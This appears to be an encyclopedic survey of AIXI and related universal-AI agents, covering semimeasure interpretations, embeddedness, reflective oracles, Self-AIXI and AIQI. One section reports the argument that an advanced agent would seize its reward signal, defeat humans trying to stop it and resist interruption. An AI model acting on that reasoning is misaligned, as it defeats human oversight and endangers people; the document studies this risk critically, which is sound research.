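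Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimated probability of death on its actual path goes to zero, whether or not the environment is dangerous. AIXI becomes overconfident only by surviving real risks. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gathers no evidence that jumping is safe and can go on believing that it would be fatal.

### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

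A program in AIXI's mixture that stops printing may simply have run out of predictions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose that it can equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then stands for a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

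To choose an action, the agent must reduce this set of distributions to a single number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which extends averaging to probabilities that are not additive. For bounded utilities, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. In effect, the agent assumes that the missing probability goes to the worst continuation.

If 0 is the smallest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so ignorance and death give the same value. AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore acts the same way under both readings. The readings can differ when the smallest reward is not 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

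| Policy | Value if the missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The agent receives no reward after the interaction ends under the death reading, but under the ignorance reading it assumes it will still receive the minimum reward of 1. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2 and makes that the better of the two policies.

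Under the ignorance reading, shifting the reward scale also no longer affects the agent's choices. Subtracting 1 from every possible reward lowers the worst continuation by the same amount as the others, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the ten-cycle example, ending the interaction would be worth −10 after the subtraction, and the agent would continue. But if the interaction really ends, as in the example with action 2, the agent's estimate includes rewards it will never receive. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They mention rescaling the probabilities as an alternative, though no single way of doing so is clearly correct.

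Their paper also replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, which can score entire histories and need not involve rewards. The main condition is continuity, meaning that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist, because the agent may always do better by waiting one more cycle. If some program can approximate the utility function from below, then some program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This is not generally possible for the value under the death reading with negative rewards. The result for the Choquet value does not by itself make AIXI easier to compute.

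A utility function over histories can depend on the agent's own actions, so a designer could give a low score to any history in which the agent programs the delusion box. But the designer would have to recognise every action that amounts to doing so, and the theory provides no method for this.

### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Ring and Orseau put the delusion box in the environment for their agent to find. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would look for an equivalent in the real world, because it cannot tell from experience what its rewards are for.

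Suppose a supervisor presses a button to reward a robot whenever a room is clean. Everything the robot has seen fits two hypotheses equally well: that clean rooms produce reward, and that button presses do. The second hypothesis is true, so no observation can refute it.

The conclusion that the agent will intervene depends on several premises:

1. The agent plans its actions to achieve a goal that it infers from its rewards.
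2. It is good enough at forming hypotheses to consider that the goal might be the reward signal itself.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended.
4. It understands the value of information, and testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough to include some way of controlling the signal.
6. It can outmanoeuvre less capable agents, including people, who try to stop it.

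A calculation like the one for the risky action R shows that the agent should try pressing the button itself even if it thinks this is unlikely to work. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 per cycle by cleaning and has 1,000 cycles left. It could spend one cycle pressing the button. If that works, it can receive 1 in every cycle, a total gain of 200. If it fails, the robot loses 0.8. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the robot assigns a probability of more than about 0.4% to success.

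The result changes if the robot thinks people might punish tampering by ending all its rewards. It then stands to lose 800, and it leaves the button alone if it thinks this punishment is at least a quarter as likely as success. The deterrent works only while people can detect the tampering and respond to it, and under premise 6 they can't.

An agent that controls its reward can still increase its expected total by making interruption less likely, and it can always take some further precaution. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning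 agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The 2022 paper considers several remedies and raises concerns about each. They include training the agent to imitate people, making it risk-averse, and giving it a short horizon (myopia). With a horizon of one cycle, the robot presses the button only if it is more than 80% sure it will work. But a robot that is already sure will still press it, and an agent with so short a horizon cannot carry out long tasks.

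The main objection, which the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made in 2022, is that a system trained with rewards need not aim at reward. In the usual training of a neural network, reward adjusts the network's parameters so that the behaviour that preceded it becomes more likely. The trained network may never represent or predict reward. A robot trained this way might have acquired a tendency to clean rooms, and would have no particular reason to press the button.

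This objection is to premise 1. On this view, the rewards are ambiguous, but the trained system isn't trying to resolve the ambiguity in order to plan for more reward. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI or MC-AIXI-CTW, which both choose actions by expected reward. For a trained network, premise 1 is a claim about what training produces. Training might favour a network that models its own reward process, if doing so earned more reward across many tasks. AIXI's theory can't show that this happens, because it starts from an agent that already maximises reward.

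## An agent outside its own world, 2014 to 2025

In AIXI's formula, the agent and the environment exchange only actions and percepts, so the environment cannot change how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not suspect that the game is simulating the player. A real AI system is part of the world it tries to predict, and other agents in that world may try to predict the system.

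### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's mixture contains every environment that a program can approximate from below. An environment that contained AIXI's own hardware would have to reproduce AIXI's calculations, and no program can do that. If a deterministic program in the mixture displayed the action AIXI would take after every possible history, running it would compute AIXI, which is uncomputable on every reference machine.

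None of the programs AIXItl considers can fully imitate it either, because it runs far longer in each cycle than any of them.

AIXI can still be predictable in some situations. If it always plays the safe action S, a one-line program predicts its actions perfectly. The gap matters when AIXI's behaviour depends on its history in ways that no program in the mixture can reproduce.

### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objected to the separation of agent and environment. Bensinger (2014) presented the case in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about a robot that runs AIXI, or something close to it, on a computer in its body. AIXI can learn physics, including what anvils do to metal boxes. It may even learn to predict the readings of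 a sensor pointed at its own memory cells. According to the dialogue, it still cannot represent the idea that its future behaviour depends on those cells, and a punishment after the anvil has fallen would come too late to teach it anything.

AIXI can represent part of the danger. Its mixture includes programs that stop producing output, and an agent with non-negative rewards avoids an action it expects to end its percepts. Bensinger replied that such a program describes everything ending, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. This distinction need not affect the choices of an agent that cares only about rewards, but it matters to designers who want the agent to care about what happens after it is gone.

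Damage that changes the agent without ending it is harder to represent. Suppose a robot has ten cycles left and can earn a reward of 1 per cycle by careful work. Pulling a lever gives an immediate reward of 2 but sends a surge through the processor, after which the robot issues random commands worth 0.2 per cycle. Pulling the lever is therefore worth 2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8, compared with 10 for working. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will keep choosing well, so AIXI may value the lever at 2 + 9 × 1 = 11.

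Experiencing a weaker surge might not correct this. Suppose the surge scrambles the robot's commands for a few cycles before the processor recovers. If the history records the scrambled commands as the robot's actions, it shows the world responding to them as usual. Every program in the mixture takes actions as given, so none loses weight for failing to predict the scrambling.

It would help if the agent ignored the recorded commands and recalculated what it would have chosen after each past percept. If a camera shows how its arm really moved, the surge then looks like a rule of the environment, under which, for a few cycles, the arm did not do what the agent chose. A short program can express that rule, and AIXI can learn from it that surges reduce its reward. But a real machine could only approximate the recalculation, and might mistake its past calculation errors for outside interference.

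### Training, near-misses and other machines

The simplest reply to the anvil objection is training. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a character in the dialogue proposes lowering AIXI's rewards a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and rewarding it for each step away from the rim of a volcano. This can work for dangers that the trainers foresee, but it teaches the agent that lifting anvils lowers its reward, not that a magnet or a leaking pipe could destroy the same processor. The agent would have to infer from the examples what the dangers have in common.

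People are not born with this knowledge either. One commenter on Bensinger's post wrote that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' precautions. Bensinger agreed that any agent needs data, and said his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually formed one. But he doubted that AIXI would ever become consistently rational about its own hardware. People form roughly accurate models of how drugs, food and injuries will affect their minds, and he argued that no amount of data would let AIXI do the same.

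Near-misses provide some of the missing evidence. Another commenter imagined an AIXI agent running on several machines in different places that share all their data. Whenever one of them is destroyed, the agent stops seeing and acting in that place, and it can learn this from its percepts. To predict what happens when the last machine is destroyed, it can apply the same rule, "destroying a machine blacks out its location". A program that makes an exception for the last machine has to be longer. If the exception takes 10 extra bits, the plain rule has 1,024 times the weight, and it predicts no further observations or reward. The commenter limited his claim to the loss of whole machines. If someone cut the cables between them, the agent would split into several, and he was no longer sure that it could learn to behave sensibly.

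Watching other machines provides similar evidence. A third commenter proposed putting several copies of AIXItl in a room with cameras, mirrors and a socket through which each could read the others' percepts. When an anvil hits one machine, the rest read garbage from it. The shortest program that explains all the machines, including the observer, might treat them alike and so predict garbage for the observer too. A fourth commenter objected that destroying machine B does not interrupt machine A's percepts, so for A it is only one more percept. That is true, but A can still generalise from it. The more serious difficulty is that A cannot fully model B, because B is as powerful as A. But A could learn a simpler regularity, such as "machines that look like this one stop working when something heavy lands on them", and this may be enough to keep it away from anvils.

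A commenter quoted in the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI* made the most general reply. If there is a correct way for an agent to reason about itself as a physical object, and a computer program can carry it out, then that program is already among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI will therefore eventually predict the robot's percepts about as well as that program could, at least for the actions it takes, which answers the objection as far as prediction is concerned. The objection about planning remains, because the formula uses the programs only to predict percepts and computes AIXI's later actions on the assumption that it will choose the best ones.

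An AIXI agent that survives its early life with some supervision can learn to avoid many causes of damage, so the claim that AIXI must destroy itself is too strong. But ordinary learning does not remove the problem, because the formula gives the agent no general way to learn that damage could change its choices. The critics also wanted more than an agent that survives. A comment on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, another post from the same debate, lists remaining problems, including which prior over universes to use, how an agent finds the processes in a universe that are equivalent to itself, and how it should modify itself given that it is made of parts.

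### Treating actions as part of the world

The obvious repair is to let the same hypotheses explain both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter, who studied this approach under the name "joint AIXI", note that people usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. In joint AIXI, Solomonoff's mixture predicts the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as one sequence, and the agent plans with the probability the mixture gives each percept after the history and the latest action.

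In joint AIXI, an action changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose the agent can play S or R, and two programs for the whole history have equal weight. Program P makes the agent play S with probability 0.9 and always gives a reward of 1. Program Q makes the agent play S with probability 0.1 and never gives a reward. The reward doesn't depend on the action in either program. But if the agent plays S, P's weight rises to 0.9, and if it plays R, P's weight falls to 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore expects 0.9 from S and 0.1 from R, and plays S. Ordinary AIXI takes actions as given, so its weights stay equal and it expects 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI judges an action by what it would be evidence for, as evidential decision theory does, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes.

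Joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can reproduce, so the usual theorems about prediction do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They used a simple environment in which each percept copies the preceding action bit. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture gives to the next percept matching does not converge to 1, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture always gives that run at least a fixed positive probability, because "copy the action" is one of its environments.

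The failure disappears if the agent rescales the mixture's predictions at each step so that they sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the rescaled version learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. The probability of a wrong percept shrinks to zero with or without rescaling, so the probability missing from the unscaled version's predictions must lie in the semimeasure's shortfall, the probability that no percept comes next. An agent that treated the shortfall as its chance of dying could expect death again and again in a harmless world.

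These theorems address only part of the anvil objection, because they concern only prediction and nothing in the copying environment can damage the agent. The adversary may also use sequences that joint AIXI would never choose, so it remains unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well when it picks its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter left open whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, though they thought it unlikely, and they gave no bound on how long learning takes.

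In 2012, Orseau and Ring described an agent that consists only of some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions says much about intelligence. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, place a limited agent inside a universal computer such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Unlike AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, such an agent always has less capacity than its world. They also replace AIXI's goal of maximising reward with "interactivity", a measure of how far the agent can keep its future behaviour complex and yet predictable from its past. An agent that stops learning falls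 short on this measure.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), aims to give guarantees for learning agents when the true environment may not be among their hypotheses.

### The grain of truth problem

The same problem arises when an AIXI agent meets another agent. If two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment, and neither has a correct model of that environment. They cannot solve this by simulating each other, because a full simulation of the first would include its simulation of the second, which would include a simulation of the first, and so on without end.

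In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each playing optimally given its beliefs about the others. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, if every player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. They called this probability a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains each player's best response when it is uncertain which of those strategies the others use.

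Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round, and defecting earns a higher reward in that round whatever the other player does. One such class contains the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever", for every t, together with the one that never defects first. A player who expects the other to defect from round 50 does best to defect from round 49, which is another strategy in the class. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is enough to break the property, because the best response is then no longer in the class. A Bayesian agent typically has to be more powerful than everything it models, as AIXI is.

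### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may also consult the oracle. Each question names a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

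1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.
3. In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The third rule deals with the liar paradox. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

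| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either | yes |
| 0 | 1 | always yes | no |

Any fixed answer about this program would be wrong, so a reflective oracle tosses a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the third rule applies.

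The rule also covers programs that sometimes run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. In the stricter version of the definition, it switches from yes to no at a single point in between, say 0.4. A program can locate this point to within about a thousandth in ten questions by halving the interval each time. It can then treat T as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This splits the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs, and the split is the same for every program that consults the oracle.

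The first proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to find one, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that approaches one in the limit. It lists all possible questions in order. At stage k it assigns answers to the first k questions, as probabilities in multiples of 2^(−k), runs the programs involved for k steps, and checks that the answers have broken no rule so far. If they pass, it extends them to stage k + 1 with finer precision, and if no extension passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the procedure eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. A reflective oracle is less powerful than a halting oracle, because its random answers give a program too little information to decide whether other programs halt.

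### Agents that can model their equals

Leike and colleagues replaced AIXI's class of environments with the class of all environments produced by programs that can toss coins and query one fixed reflective oracle. The new class includes every computable environment. The weighted mixture of all its environments also belongs to the class, and a program with the oracle can act optimally in that mixture.

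To choose between actions A and B, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · [ V(A) − V(B) + 1 ]

where V is the best value attainable after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If V(A) = 0.7 and V(B) = 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the answer is yes, and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. Exact ties were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI in the limit, and here the oracle removes it. Since the agent is now a program with access to the oracle, environments that contain it belong to the class. Two such agents can each give the other positive probability.

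Matching pennies shows how the random answers help. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. Any predictable player loses, so in equilibrium both must choose at random. A Bayesian agent has no reason to randomise unless its two actions have exactly equal value. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this to argue that rational players could not learn to predict each other, because exact ties almost never occur when the payoffs are changed by small random real numbers. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reply that their class cannot contain payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how to complete programs that never finish, so it can make the two values exactly equal.

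Players who do not know the game may fail to learn good responses to each other, even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues gave both players of matching pennies dogmatic priors, which predict permanent ruin after any departure from a fixed policy. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern, but their priors deter them from trying.

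Thompson sampling restores the result, because its random draws keep it exploring. If all players in a computable game use Thompson sampling over the oracle's class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response approaches one. The players need not know the rules or even that other players exist. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so there are limit computable strategies with this guarantee. The players may still be wrong about situations that never come up, and a player that ruins itself while exploring still counts as playing a best response.

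Leike and colleagues obtained this result for unknown games in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, judged that the earlier work had not correctly stated or fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. They showed that in a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players whose priors cover the oracle's class eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, without using Thompson sampling or knowing that the others are Bayesian.

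Both results require all players to consult the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and their answers can differ wherever the rules don't determine them. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify for people or for independently built machines. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

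An agent with a reflective oracle can model agents as powerful as itself, but in the 2016 construction it still treats its own actions as outside its model. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues removed this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). They built on Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant that predicts its own actions. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its environment together. The agent starts with a Solomonoff prior over universes, predicts its next percepts and actions, and updates on both.

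Such a model can include a universe in which the agent issues random commands after a surge, which AIXI's model could not do in the lever example. If the agent evaluates its options using the actions it predicts it will actually take, it can value the lever at 3.8 instead of 11. It still needs evidence from near-misses or from other machines to give that universe enough weight.

Meulemans and colleagues were mainly interested in cooperation. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same AI agent play one round without communicating. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A causal reasoner takes the twin's choice as fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 4c + 1, so defecting is always better. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about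 the twin's. If it gives probability q to the twin making the same choice, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so it cooperates when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two embedded agents with q above this threshold get 3 each, compared with 1 each for two causal reasoners.

In much of the earlier work on cooperation between similar agents, the agents could read each other's source code or were given a similarity score. In this theory the similarity comes from the prior. Suppose that describing one agent takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated agents of this size needs about 2,000 bits to describe them, while one with two copies might need 1,020. The universe with copies then starts with 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. Their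 result does not guarantee that the similarity is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem about behaviour is that agents with a grain of truth converge to within any ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The theorem does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate. An agent that always defects gets no evidence about what its twin would do if the agent cooperated, so its beliefs about that may stay wrong. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between the agents instead of the agents' beliefs about those similarities, but the convergence theorem covers only the subjective version.

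The grain of truth again comes from reflective oracles, so agents with different oracles are not guaranteed to predict each other. The case for cooperation also depends on accepting evidential reasoning. A defender of causal decision theory would reply that the twin has either cooperated or not, that defecting earns more reward in both cases, and that an agent should not give up that extra reward just because cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an agent that is part of the world has no grounds for treating its own choice as independent of its copies' choices.

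## Later computable agents, 2012 to 2026: richer models and less search

MC-AIXI-CTW had two serious limitations in 2011. Its suffix trees could represent only patterns in the recent past, and the agent had to simulate hundreds or thousands of futures for every decision. Some later researchers gave the agent richer models, while others reduced the search or, in one case, eliminated it. In a separate line of work, researchers train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor.

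### Richer models

Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter proposed in 2009, maps each history to one of a small number of states and then treats the environment as a Markov decision process. A good map can make the model far smaller. If a rule depends on whether the last 20 bits contain an odd number of ones, a suffix tree needs about a million leaves to represent it, but a map that computes this parity needs only two states. In 2014 Hutter showed that every environment has a map for which the best policy in the small process is nearly optimal in the original environment. Kim and Lee point out that this result doesn't cover how an agent would learn the map, and that the theorems about learning a map don't cover how well the agent then acts.

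In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng combined this idea with CTW. Their agent describes histories with features written in higher-order logic, selects a useful subset of them, and runs a generalised form of CTW over the resulting states. They tested it on controlling an epidemic in a large contact network. A suffix tree over raw observations is impractical here, because even 1,000 people, each either infected or healthy, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combined states. A feature such as "more than a tenth of recent tests were positive" reduces the information to a single bit.

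Someone still has to supply the features, and if a useful one is missing, no amount of data will make up for it. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter addressed this in 2024 with an agent that accepts new models from a human operator while it runs. It keeps an exact mixture over its current set of models and adjusts their weights with a variant of Hedge, an algorithm that shifts weight towards models that have recently performed well. They again tested the agent on epidemic control. Both agents can represent much more than MC-AIXI-CTW, but people supply much of the knowledge that AIXI would find by searching through programs.

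### Self-AIXI

MC-AIXI-CTW may simulate thousands of futures to choose one action, but it learns nothing lasting from them. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero do learn from their search, by training a neural network to predict the moves it recommends. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) goes further with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

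Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture over environments ν, with weights w. The other is a mixture over policies π, with weights ω, which it updates by Bayes' rule on its own past actions as if they were data. It chooses

aₜ = argmax_{a} Σ_{π} ω(π | h) Σ_{ν} w(ν | h) · V_ν(π, h a)

where V_ν(π, h a) is the value in ν of taking action a now and following π from then on. The formula contains a single maximum, over the current action, where AIXI's has one for every future cycle. Each choice is therefore only a one-step improvement on what the agent expects itself to do. But the improved actions enter the history, and, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the policy mixture can recognise the pattern and predict that similar improvements will follow. The next improvement then builds on a better forecast.

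Catt and colleagues proved that the value of Self-AIXI converges in expectation to that of AIXI under two conditions. The policy mixture must give positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy, which is a grain of truth problem because that policy depends on the mixture. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its expected shortfall after the worst available action is less than 1/α times its expected shortfall after the action it takes, where α is the discount factor. With α = 0.99, the first shortfall can exceed the second by only about 1%.

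A small example shows what can go wrong without the second condition. In each round, the agent picks door A or door B, then presses a red or a blue button. Behind A, both buttons give a reward of 0.6. Behind B, red gives 1 and blue gives 0. The agent knows these rules. Its policy mixture contains two equally weighted policies that always pick A, but one would press red behind B and the other blue.

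| First move | AIXI's estimate | Self-AIXI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Door A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Door B | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |

Self-AIXI picks A. If it ever chose B, it would then press red, so one of the two policies describes it perfectly. But it never chooses B, so the weights never change, and it earns 0.6 per round forever while AIXI earns 1.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic cases. Following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, Kim and Lee regard the condition as unjustified, and they removed the need for it by making the agent occasionally act at random. In the example, a random move eventually takes the agent through door B, where it almost always presses red. The policy that presses blue then loses nearly all its weight, and the estimate for B rises towards 1. Because the modified agent never stops making random moves, it comes only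 within some margin ε of the optimum.

The grain of truth remains an assumption. Wyeth and colleagues applied reflective oracles to this problem in 2025. They also suggest that Self-AIXI arguably describes how people plan, because people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

In a short experiment, Catt and colleagues compared approximations of the two agents. Both approximations used CTW for prediction and Monte Carlo tree search to estimate values. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

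### AIQI: predicting the return directly

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to work out how much reward its predicted actions would earn. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts how much reward will follow each action without such a model. Kim and Lee describe it as the first "model-free" agent proven to be asymptotically near-optimal in general environments. An earlier algorithm, Compress and Control (Veness and colleagues, 2015), also predicted future reward, but its analysis covered only fully observable Markov environments.

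The quantity that AIQI predicts is the H-step return, the discounted reward over the next H cycles:

R = (1 − α) · (rₜ + α · rₜ₊₁ + … + α^(H−1) · rₜ₊H₋₁)

It rounds R down to one of B equally spaced levels, to leave only finitely many values to predict. With α = 0.5, H = 3 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which rounds down to 0.5 if B = 4.

AIQI then applies universal induction to the sequence of rounded returns. It keeps a weighted mixture of predictors, each of which maps a history and an action to probabilities for the B return levels, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It takes the action with the highest average predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random.

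The return for an action becomes known only H − 1 cycles later. With H = 3, the return for cycle 9 still depends on future rewards when the agent is in cycle 10. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and each handles every Nth cycle. With N = 3, the mixture for cycle 10 learns from the returns for cycles 1, 4 and 7. The return for cycle 7 covers the rewards in cycles 7, 8 and 9, which the agent already has.

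### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that in every environment in the class, with probability one, its value eventually stays within ε of the best attainable. AIXI cannot meet this standard for ε below ¼, because it is deterministic. The theorem requires the settings in the table, which also lists their values for α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

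| Setting | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, τ | at most ε(1 − α)/10 | 0.001 |
| Levels, B | at least 10/(ε(1 − α)) | 1,000 |
| Horizon, H | rewards beyond H have at most ε(1 − α)/10 of the total weight | 66 cycles |
| Number of mixtures, N | at least H + log_α(ε/5) | 104 |

The argument starts from the convergence of the predictions. As the mixtures learn, AIQI's estimate for each action approaches the true value of taking that action and then continuing as AIQI, up to small errors from rounding and from the limited horizon. The action it takes is then nearly the best first step. Call the remaining one-step loss δ₁. The full shortfall δ satisfies

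δ(now) ≤ α · δ(one cycle later, on average) + δ₁(now)

and applying this inequality repeatedly shrinks the first term, leaving a discounted sum of one-step losses. If each of these is at most 0.005 and α = 0.9, the sum is at most 0.05. The cycles in this chain follow a better policy's actions, which AIQI itself may seldom take. Random exploration gives every short sequence of actions some minimum probability, so the predictions have to become accurate for those sequences too. This is the step that fails in the example with the two doors.

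The remaining assumption is again a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own future behaviour and hence on the mixtures. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, so a computer cannot run the agent in the theorem. Under the same kind of assumption, interacting AIQI agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

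Cohen and colleagues described a danger of constant exploration that applies to AIQI. If an action that ends all reward is always available, the agent will eventually take it.

AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching someone else. In an example based on Kim and Lee's proof, a game gives a reward of 1 if the player chooses action 1 at every step, 0.2 if the player starts with another action, and 0 if the player starts with action 1 but later chooses something else. AIQI watches a player who sticks with action 1 to the end in only a tenth of the games that start with it. It learns that starting with action 1 leads to an average reward of 0.1 and that starting differently leads to 0.2, so it prefers to start differently. An agent that models the environment could learn the rules from the same games and get a reward of 1 every time. AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that it generates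 itself.

### AIQI-CTW against MC-AIXI-CTW

Kim and Lee also built a runnable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses CTW to predict the bits of the rounded returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the problems from 2011, giving both agents the same context depth and horizon. The table compares MC-AIXI-CTW's budget in their comparison with the budget it needed in 2011 to play at or near the optimum.

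| | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations per decision, 2011 | 5,000 | 250 | 500 |
| Simulations per decision, 2026 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW's cycles, 2011 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 25,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW's cycles, 2026 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AIQI-CTW's cycles, 2026 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

They ran each experiment with eight random seeds and plotted a moving average of reward against computing time, but gave no numerical scores. They report that AIQI-CTW had the advantage in all three problems under the restricted budget.

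Part of the reason is that AIQI-CTW does less computation per decision. In rock-paper-scissors, it calculates probabilities for nine levels of return after each of three actions, or 27 in all, while MC-AIXI-CTW samples 200 futures of four cycles each, or 800 simulated cycles. An agent that decides faster can collect more experience in the same time, which is an advantage when experience is easy to gather, as in a computer game.

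The comparison doesn't show that AIQI-CTW would win with more computing time. Kim and Lee chose the budget and ran the baseline themselves, using a public Python version of MC-AIXI-CTW. To keep the running time manageable, they shortened the baseline's runs and cut its simulations in the grid. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The exploration settings differed too. In rock-paper-scissors, the baseline's probability of taking a random action fell only from 99.9% to 95% over its 5,000-cycle learning period.

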